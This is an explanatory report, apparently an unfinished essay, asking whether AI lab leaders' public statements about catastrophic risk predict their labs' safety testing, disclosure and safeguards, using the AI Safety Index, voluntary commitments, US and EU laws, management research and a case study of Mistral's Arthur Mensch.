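# Whether AI lab founders' beliefs about catastrophic risk predict their labs' safety practices

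## How beliefs and safety practices can be observed

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, differ widely in how they test those systems for dangerous abilities, how much they publish about the tests, and which safeguards they apply. Their founders also differ widely in how likely they say AI is to kill large numbers of people or slip out of human control. A natural hypothesis is that founders who fear catastrophe run more careful labs than founders who think the fear is overblown.

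Three labs show why founders' beliefs can't be assumed to predict safety practices. Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of the French lab Mistral, dismisses warnings of extreme risk, and Mistral came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies twice a year. But Elon Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and his lab, xAI, got an F in the same index. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with safety as its stated purpose, but the company has published almost nothing that outsiders could assess.

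### Risk, belief and practice

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or comparable harm across a society, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Existential risk is the extreme case of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A leader can take one more seriously than the other. In a 2024 interview that the Future of Life Institute quotes, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta agreed that concern about bioweapons made sense but put deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks".

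Safety practice is what a lab observably does in three areas: testing, disclosure and safeguards. Testing includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack. Disclosure means telling outsiders what the tests found, usually in a system card, a report the lab publishes with the model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. Safeguards are measures to stop misuse or failure, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and restricting who may use it. A lab that releases open weights, trained parameters that anyone can download, gives up part of its control over these safeguards, because users can run the model without the filters or retrain it.

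Many labs also publish a safety framework, a document that describes which model abilities would be dangerous and what the lab will do when it finds them. Publishing a framework discloses the lab's plans, but outsiders can only partly check whether the lab follows them.

Founders' beliefs are harder to observe than their labs' safety practices. Outsiders cannot know what a founder privately thinks, and a chief executive who is raising money or lobbying lawmakers has reasons to overstate or understate their concern about risk. The closest available evidence is stated belief, meaning what a leader says in public about catastrophic risk.

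A leader's statement also doesn't establish the company's position. Musk backed a California AI safety bill in 2024, yet xAI took no public stance on the state bills that followed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a public statement on extinction risk, while Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent Google, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Mistral has signed the two main pledges on severe AI risk, which is some evidence of what the company thought prudent to sign but very little evidence of what Mensch believes.

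Mensch, Musk, Sutskever and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all founded their labs. At some labs, though, the person whose views matter is a chief executive or a hired head of AI. The comparison therefore includes Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai, and Alexandr Wang, who now oversees Meta's AI work but joined long after Zuckerberg founded the company. They are included because a belief can change testing or release only if the person who holds it has the authority to order the change.

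### Coding what leaders say

A simple rubric sorts leaders by their public statements.

| Code | What the leader has said in public | A clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | AI could cause a catastrophe, and this is a reason to act now | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25% |
| Silent or mixed | Nothing on record, or statements that point both ways | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who rarely speaks in public |
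| Dismisses | The risk is unfounded, unscientific or a pretext | Arthur Mensch of Mistral |

The code for a leader's beliefs is based on the leader's own words, not the lab's conduct. If good testing could earn a leader the label "warns", the comparison between belief and practice would be circular. An open letter counts as a leader's statement only if the leader signed it. Each code needs a date because people change what they say. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that machine intelligence was something to be afraid of, and in 2025 that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

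Liang's silence is poor evidence that he is indifferent to catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval.

Mensch is easier to code, though one of his remarks is ambiguous. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports his view that the fascination with AI outsmarting humans is "very religious", and that as an atheist he does not believe in artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work. In 2026 he told Le Monde that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". Both remarks fit the code "dismisses". In September 2026 he charged that the safety debate hides rivals' "negligence" (International Business Times, *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). That remark would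 be hard to code on its own, because an accusation of negligence presupposes that something can go wrong. Mensch also says he takes seriously AI's influence on how people think and vote, so "dismisses" describes only a leader's view of catastrophic risk, not of other harms.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of the Canadian lab Cohere, is the hard case to code. He said in 2023 that long-term risk should be studied but should not drive public policy. "Silent or mixed" seems the better code for this remark, because someone who thought the question empty would be unlikely to support studying it. A stricter coder would classify the remark as dismissal, since it denies the risk any influence on current policy. The choice does not affect comparisons based on the AI Safety Index, which does not grade Cohere, but it does affect how one reads Cohere's own record.

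### What a signatory promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, date from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the outset, among them Mistral, Cohere, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which now trades as Z.ai. The text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits a signatory to

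- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and during training where appropriate;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and decline to develop or deploy a model if it cannot;
- publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and be open about how it carries the framework out.

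The commitments are voluntary, and the text specifies no inspector or penalty. It also covers only "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a lab some way behind the leaders could argue it has nothing to report. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai had signed but not published a framework by June 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary, but it is tied to a law, the AI Act. The Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and following the code is one of the ways they can show compliance. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models that could cause large-scale harm. For such a model, a signatory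 writes a safety framework, runs evaluations, and decides in advance which tiers of risk it will accept, with a safety margin. It proceeds only if the model falls within those tiers. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release and reports serious incidents to regulators, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

Much of this paperwork goes to the AI Office rather than the public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risk, so a lab could comply without publishing anything. Under the timetable as it stood in July 2025, the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

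### How the AI Safety Index works

The index is the broadest available comparison of labs' safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They used system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results, press reports and a survey of each company. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

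Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, based on written descriptions of what each grade requires rather than by ranking the companies. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give more weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who find flaws. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, and Mistral lowest, at 0.33.

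Cohere and Safe Superintelligence have no score. The institute chose companies by their models' ranking on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier systems, while ensuring that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Any judgement of these two labs has to rest on documents and what is missing from them.

The reviewers work mainly from what companies disclose. The institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A lab that tests carefully and publishes nothing would look much like a lab that does not test. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey, so they lost the chance to supply evidence as well as the credit for replying, which is one of the 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)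 notes that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The reviewers set the grades, but the institute picked the reviewers and the indicators. It also gave existential safety its own domain, while acknowledging that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. A sceptic can fairly object that a company loses marks for rejecting the publisher's premise. That objection applies less to the facts behind the indicators, such as whether Mistral has published a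 safety framework.

Some indicators score what leaders say, which is a more awkward problem for a study of belief and practice. One assesses whether a company and its leadership publicly recognise catastrophic risk, and the evidence given to reviewers includes Mensch's remarks about religion and Musk's warnings. Another records who endorsed the institute's own open letter of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence; Z.ai's entry notes that Zhang signed. In the information-sharing domain, the description of a D grade mentions messaging that "downplays risks". A leader's dismissive statements can therefore lower a lab's score regardless of its testing, so some of the association between belief and score results from how the score is built.

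Outsiders can't tell exactly how much those indicators affect the grades, because there are no fixed weights and the individual grades are confidential. They can set aside the whole information-sharing domain, or compare single facts such as whether a framework exists. The effect looks small for Mistral, since its D- for information sharing was the best of its six grades.

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced an index that tests models rather than assessing leaders. It sends models harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type, then scores how often they refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. One of its five evaluations tries common tricks for getting around refusals. The index covers only safeguards, and only for harms that almost everyone condemns. Release policy also affects the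 scores, because the firm tests proprietary models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without the separate filters (safety classifiers) that screen requests and answers.

### What "predict" means

In its weakest sense, "predict" means an association across labs, so that knowing how a leader talks about catastrophic risk would let someone guess the lab's safety grades better than chance. With only nine graded companies, one or two exceptions can change the result.

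Another test is to follow a single lab as its leader, or the leader's message, changes, because much else about the company stays the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave xAI a score of 1.17 and Meta 1.10. By July 2026, xAI had dropped to 0.65, although Musk was still warning of extinction, and Meta had risen to 1.32 under its new AI leadership. Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer in the meantime.

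The strongest sense of "predict" is causal, meaning that the lab would act differently if its leader held different beliefs and everything else stayed the same. Neither kind of comparison establishes that. A new law or a large customer can change a lab's practices whatever its founder thinks, and a lab's business interests can also shape its founder's beliefs. A company that trails its competitors and gives away its models' weights has a commercial reason to call catastrophic risk exaggerated, so its market position could explain both that claim and its limited testing. The evidence for causation would be better if a lab took a costly precaution that neither law nor customers demanded, against a danger its leader had already named.

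## Four explanations and what each predicts

Labs might differ in their safety practices because their leaders hold different beliefs about catastrophe, because they occupy different commercial positions, because some of them release their model weights, or because they are subject to different laws. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same lab. For example, a rich lab is more likely to fall under a law with a revenue threshold, so the effects of money and legal duty are hard to separate. But each explanation makes different predictions about which labs test, what they test for and when they change their practices.

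### Belief

Founders can act on their beliefs about catastrophic risk by deciding whom to hire and how much money and computing power the safety staff get. A founder who controls the board can also protect that budget when investors object, and can hold back a release when test results are alarming. A founder who thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy has no personal reason to do any of this.

Management researchers call the general version of this idea upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. *Upper Echelons Theory* (Hambrick, 2007) restates its premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret situations, and therefore what they choose. For example, two founders might see the same ambiguous test result, and one might order more tests while the other ships the model.

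Leaders can act on their values only if they have room to choose, which management researchers call managerial discretion. AI lab leaders seem to have a lot of it, because the industry is young and has no settled standard for how much testing is enough. But a founder who has to find new investors every year has less.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, measured how much individual leaders affect corporate policies by following about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Tracking the same people across companies let them separate the manager's habits from the company's. A model that already accounted for the firm explained, on average, just over four percentage points more of the variation in policies when they added the managers' identities. The effect was larger for some decisions, such as acquisitions and cost-cutting.

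Corporate social responsibility, what a company does for others beyond its legal obligations, is a closer analogue to safety testing. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, studied ratings of it at 819 American firms under 1,199 chief executives from 1993 to 2015. They compared each chief executive with the rest of the industry in the same year and with the state of the firm when that person took over. By this method, chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ratings, slightly less than the condition of the firm they inherited did.

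That 30% depends heavily on the method. Other common techniques gave between 6.8% and 22.3%, though the lowest figure came from a sample with only 48 chief executives who had run more than one firm. One objection is that boards might replace the chief executive and change the policy at the same time, but the figure was still 26.9% when Wernicke and colleagues looked only at successions after a death, illness or normal retirement. The estimated effect was larger in industries that give managers more discretion (32.7%) than in those that give them less (27.0%). An effect near the bottom of the overall range would be almost impossible to detect among nine graded AI labs.

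These estimates cover everything about a leader, including skill and temperament, so they don't isolate the effect of beliefs. Chin, Hambrick and Treviño came closer in *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013), which measured the politics of 249 chief executives by their donations in the ten years before they got the job. Firms led by liberals advanced further in social responsibility, and the difference was greater when the chief executive had more power. Liberals' funding for such programmes also depended less on recent profits, while conservatives were "fair weather supporters" (quoted in Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR*, 2013).

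The same design can be applied to AI founders, although politics and social responsibility are quite different from AI and biological weapons, and most of these executives were not founders. A donation made before an executive's appointment can't have been caused by the job. The equivalent for an AI founder is what they said about catastrophe before they had a lab to defend.

If belief drives practice, labs whose leaders warn of particular dangers should test for those dangers, and keep doing so when money is short. Practice should also change when the leader is replaced or changes their mind. If a founder warns of extinction and has full control of a well-funded lab, but the lab still runs few tests, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, because the founder could have had more tests run. Good practice at such a lab would be weaker evidence for the explanation, because the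 staff may have brought it about. *Red, blue, and purple firms*, a study of political donations by employees of Fortune 500 companies, found that the workforce's ideology also predicted advances in social responsibility.

### Policies that don't reach the work

A lab can fail to act on its founder's sincere belief. Sociologists of organisations call a lasting gap between what an organisation says and what it does "decoupling". In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish two kinds. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as when a lab publishes a safety framework and ignores it. The second is a gap between means and ends, as when a lab runs every test it promised but the tests are too weak to find the danger.

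Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees' coworkers were friendly and said they wanted to help. But the companies revolved around product launches, so a concern that might delay one tended to go unaddressed. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and a harm that didn't happen is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The interviews covered ethics in general rather than catastrophic risk, and the companies had about 6,000 employees or more, so a smaller lab whose founder takes part in release decisions may work differently.

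More direct evidence comes from AI labs' written promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether each developer's own account of the revision disclosed the changes. By a strict standard, developers did not announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Carelessness would leave both kinds unannounced about equally often, so the difference fits decoupling better than carelessness.

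A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The study also measures what labs promise rather than what they test, and a lab could weaken its framework while testing as much as before. Even so, the study is a reason to give labs little credit for merely having a framework. How open developers are about revisions also doesn't simply depend on how much their leaders warn about risk. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

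### Danger as a reason to build

Belief in catastrophic risk can also speed a lab up. The argument is that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any single lab decides, so the outcome depends partly on how careful the leading developers are. A lab needs its own highly capable models to do safety research on them and to have much influence on rivals and lawmakers. People who take the danger seriously should therefore build the technology fast enough to stay near the front. Anthropic has defended its existence in roughly these terms.

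Much depends on whether one more lab makes the race worse. Even a careful newcomer gives the others another reason to hurry, and competition may then weaken the care that justified entering. The usual reply is that one lab staying out changes little when several well-funded companies are already racing, which is plausible for a latecomer but much less so for a lab that sets the pace. The argument for entering also has no clear limit, because nearly every founder can think of a rival who would be worse.

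A founder who accepts this argument has reasons to fund safety research, test models before release and publish methods that other labs can copy, but little reason to release later than rivals. This may help explain why some labs whose leaders warn of catastrophic risk have loosened their pledges to pause. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that executives including Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. They may have been insincere, or they may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone.

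The belief explanation could become impossible to refute if both restraint and racing count as evidence for it. Research and testing are fairer measures, since a worried founder should want them whether the lab holds back or races. Safety frameworks offer another check because many of their promises are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, tied to a specific level of model ability. A founder who thinks it right to keep building can still name in advance the point at which the lab would stop, and outsiders can watch whether it does when a model reaches that point.

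### Commercial position

Testing costs money. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. A lab that followed it would run light evaluations each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, and again after each later phase of training. It would also fully assess its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, and give outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards. A company with thousands of staff can do all this far more easily than one with a few hundred.

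A lab some way behind the leaders also has a legitimate reason to do less safety work. If its new model can do only what existing models already do, releasing it adds little danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models. It recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below. But somebody has to check whether the model really is behind in dangerous abilities, because a lab can trail on general benchmarks and still have a model that is good at cyberattacks.

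Customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank that buys a model for its staff wants to know whether it leaks confidential data or makes costly mistakes. The bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because that harm would fall mainly on other people. A lab that sells to businesses may therefore be strict about privacy and security but do very little about catastrophic risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar emphasis in companies' annual reports to the US securities regulator, where legal and competitive risks dominated what they wrote about AI. This is partly because the rules require companies to disclose risks to their business and investors rather than to society.

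Another explanation is a lab's commercial position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI firms, falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat to survival than liability for a rare catastrophe. Leading labs have the most to spend on evaluations and may also have the most to lose from a month's delay. This explanation therefore predicts that they will test and publish more than trailing labs but still release quickly.

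The belief explanation makes the same prediction for a founder who thinks it is better to build AI than to leave it to others. Evidence from a leading lab whose founder warns of catastrophe therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. The informative cases are rich labs whose leaders dismiss the risk and poorly funded labs whose leaders worry about it.

Some evidence favours commercial position. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on safety, security and transparency promises they had made to the US government. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The top six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amodei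 and Zuckerberg talk about catastrophic risk very differently, yet both their companies were in the top six.

Money can't fully explain the scores, because Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, which left it five months to publish anything, and it was not competing to build the most capable models. Being at the frontier, with the scrutiny that brings, may matter more than wealth. The scoring also favours companies that publish a lot, and members of a forum on AI safety were probably more willing to publish even before they joined.

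### When business interest shapes what founders say

A lab's commercial position can shape both what its founder says and what the lab does. The founder may still be sincere, because years of hearing arguments that suit the company can produce real belief.

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that by talking about the end of civilisation, executives made the harms AI was already causing look small and presented themselves as the only people able to control the technology. In 2023 politicians were discussing those existing harms, including discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating the AI Act. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, then praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed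 to weaken much of the Act.

The order of events fits the charge but doesn't establish a motive. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers a related argument, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It replies that technology executives dominate policy debates because of the power and resources they already have, and that existential risk gives lawmakers more reason to regulate. The American laws described below support the second point, because they address catastrophic risk and place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, including companies whose leaders had warned about that risk.

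Leaders who dismiss the risk have interests too. Strict rules on catastrophic misuse would be expensive for a trailing lab that gives away its weights, so Mensch's charge that the warnings are a diversion can be suspected of self-interest, just as the warnings can. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which covers both supporters and opponents of regulation, argues that people in the industry turn uncertainty about AI's future into a business opportunity.

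If self-interest drives leaders' statements about risk, those statements should change as the company's interests change. For example, a leader should sound less worried when the company starts releasing model weights, or more worried when a proposed law would burden rivals more than the company. Remarks that a leader made before the company existed, or that clearly hurt its interests, are better evidence of what the leader believes.

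### Openness

A leader may believe that model weights should be public because outside researchers can then examine the model, people in poorer countries can adapt it, or a few companies shouldn't control AI. A lab may also release weights without its leader believing this, for example to win users while its models are behind competitors'. The belief can influence what a leader says about risk, but the release determines which safeguards the lab can still use.

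Once people download a model, the lab loses its filters and can't see how they use it, so it can't spot abuse and ban the account. It also can't withdraw the model. If someone finds a serious flaw, the lab can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, though users can undo it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to remove this training. Only one competent group needs to do this, because it can then post the altered model for everyone else. But running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power, which keeps out some would-be attackers.

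Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts much longer, because users can't easily recover something the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted tampering more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The filtered models held up through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). But users can still supply the missing information by connecting the model to documents or a search tool.

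A lab that plans to release weights can also test its model beforehand as thoroughly as any other lab. It can retrain the model to behave badly and measure what an attacker could get from it. It can release in stages, starting with vetted researchers and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring.

Openness can therefore explain why a lab doesn't monitor use or ban accounts, but not missing tests or a missing system card. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to apply stricter thresholds than closed developers, since a release is irreversible. Their view has some credibility because they wrote the framework for Z.ai, which itself releases open weights, and for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

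If a lab offers both open and closed models, and the closed ones come with no more testing than the open ones, then releasing weights is not what limited the testing. The test of conviction is whether a lab keeps publishing its best weights once it has caught up with the leaders and could earn more by keeping them private.

### Legal duty

Legislators define which developers a law covers, give them duties and set a penalty, and the companies' lawyers then turn the duties into procedures. If legal requirements drive safety practices, changes should cluster around the dates when duties begin, labs under the same law should produce similar documents, and few should go much beyond the minimum. Zhu found a small example in Anthropic's compliance framework, where the company promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, in wording that follows California's statute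 almost exactly.

Four laws matter most for the labs compared here.

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU; the heavier duties cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties on new models from August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
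| California, SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | All: a transparency report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: a published framework and risk assessments sent to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
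| Illinois, SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework; annual independent audit; incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. Fines in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the vendor Carahsoft.

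According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese standards committee TC260 recommends that developers of open models work with open-source communities to disclose risks and define prohibited uses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) names three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, none of which had published a safety framework by November 2025.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Large American labs therefore face nearly the same legal duties, so something other than law must explain lasting differences among them. Law could still reduce the influence of leaders' beliefs over time. Wernicke and colleagues expect chief executives to matter less in heavily regulated businesses. If they are right, the gap in safety practices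 between labs with worried leaders and labs with dismissive ones should narrow as the state laws take effect.

The rules cover smaller labs unevenly. A developer that gets strong results from less computing power can stay below the thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), one that crosses California's compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a transparency report but not a safety framework. The EU's threshold is lower and has no revenue test, so a mid-sized lab may have serious duties in Europe and light ones in America. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, the drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission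 to keep the duties to the most advanced ones. The chapter also allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms.

The largest gap is for labs that train models without selling them. Much of the EU's regime applies only when a company places a model on the market, and California requires a transparency report only when a company releases one. Illinois requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used internally, but only large developers have to provide them, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A lab with no product or revenue would have to do little under these laws beyond reporting serious incidents, however capable the model it was training.

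## Mistral: a founder who dismisses extreme risk

Mistral seems to clearly support the belief explanation. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismisses catastrophic risk more openly than the leader of any other company in the AI Safety Index, and Mistral has the lowest score. Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind's Paris lab, founded Mistral in April 2023 with two former Meta engineers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The company trains language models, gives away the weights of many of them, and sells software and computing capacity, mostly to large companies and public bodies.

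### What Mensch has said

Mensch attended the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. He made his remarks about religion and atheism five months later, in a New York Times interview. Hogg reports that he also said there that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". Mensch has called for light regulation in Europe, which Hogg suggests might partly explain why he plays down AI's dangers.

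Rejecting the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't rule out catastrophe, because a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid without matching people at most kinds of work. The 2024 remarks were about machines outsmarting humans and barely addressed misuse by humans.

In 2025 Mensch called deskilling the biggest AI risk, according to a headline listed in the encyclopedia entry *Arthur Mensch*. Deskilling is when people lose abilities because they leave the work to machines. By that June he was also criticising American companies for using fear of AI as marketing, according to Wolfenstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

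Mensch sounded milder about AGI in January 2026. A Global Advisors newsletter quotes him on a podcast calling it "a north star", a direction for improving a system over time rather than something that would solve a company's problems all at once. The same month, at his old engineering school, he compared AI to an electrician's work because both are about what you do with megawatts, according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026).

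Mensch gave his bluntest dismissal of extreme risk on 20 February 2026, when Le Monde and the radio station France Inter interviewed him at an AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman had just proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy, and Dario Amodei had published an essay on the risks of advanced AI, including biological weapons. Le Monde's report, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes Mensch as replying, "Those extreme risks are still science fiction." He called the speeches about them diversions, "very deliberately crafted". The newspaper connects his reply to scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, so it is unclear whether he also meant to dismiss the risk of biological weapons.

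On 12 May he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records him saying that an American competitor is very good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). He was answering a question about Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted access to because of its hacking abilities. The broadcaster franceinfo later used the same phrase in a headline about his view that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to "solidify monopolies" (reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur). In September he accused his rivals of negligence.

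Mensch has not refused to discuss the subject. The French institute Ifri announced a dialogue on AI's systemic risks between him and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has long warned that AI will outsmart people (*AI and Systemic Risks*).

By contrast, his co-founder Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said in May 2026 that "we are probably going to see AGI or superintelligence" very soon, according to Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem*. Lample worried that Europe might not have access to such systems. So a founder can expect superintelligence soon and still treat it mainly as something to obtain.

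### His argument, and the dangers he takes seriously

Mensch argues against the warnings by pointing to how AI improves. He told the inquiry that AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws had been rising steadily and predictably for six months at every leading developer. On this view, no single lab is about to make a leap that would justify special alarm, and a company that presents its own model as uniquely dangerous is advertising that model.

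He also suggests that alarm about AI would strengthen large American firms if it led to heavier regulation. Regulation adds costs that only solid companies can bear, he said, and those firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels to shape the rules in their favour. He sees a greater danger in a few companies controlling the assistants through which people get their information. In Delhi he said the real near-term risk was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote", and that the people who talk about extreme risks owned the tools for it. In a speech at the same summit he warned against concentrating AI power in a few corporations and said that countries must own and control their systems (Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026)).

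Dependence on foreign suppliers worries him for similar reasons. A supplier that runs essential services can cut them off, and he told the inquiry that the French army could not let Mythos scan its code. He also warned of a social danger, saying that AI will destroy jobs or change them very fast, compete for scarce electricity and multiply Europe's trade deficit in services. He called the combination "explosive".

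These are serious concerns, and some of them are compatible with the warnings he rejects. Steady progress across the industry would make a dangerous ability easier to foresee, but it would also mean that more companies had it. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it would profit from regulation. Mensch could be suspected of the same self-interest, since buying from Mistral would help with nearly every danger he lists. He also made all of these statements after founding the company, which makes them weaker evidence of what he believes.

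Mensch cares how people use AI in war, but he assigns the responsibility elsewhere. Mistral works with the French armed forces, and he told the inquiry that a company has no democratic legitimacy to tell an army what it may do with the technology. He thinks Mistral's duty is to explain how reliable its tools are. After Pope Leo XIV called for international regulation and warned against AI in warfare, Mensch answered that Europe needed its own capabilities because its adversaries were already using AI, RTÉ reported.

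### What Mistral discloses

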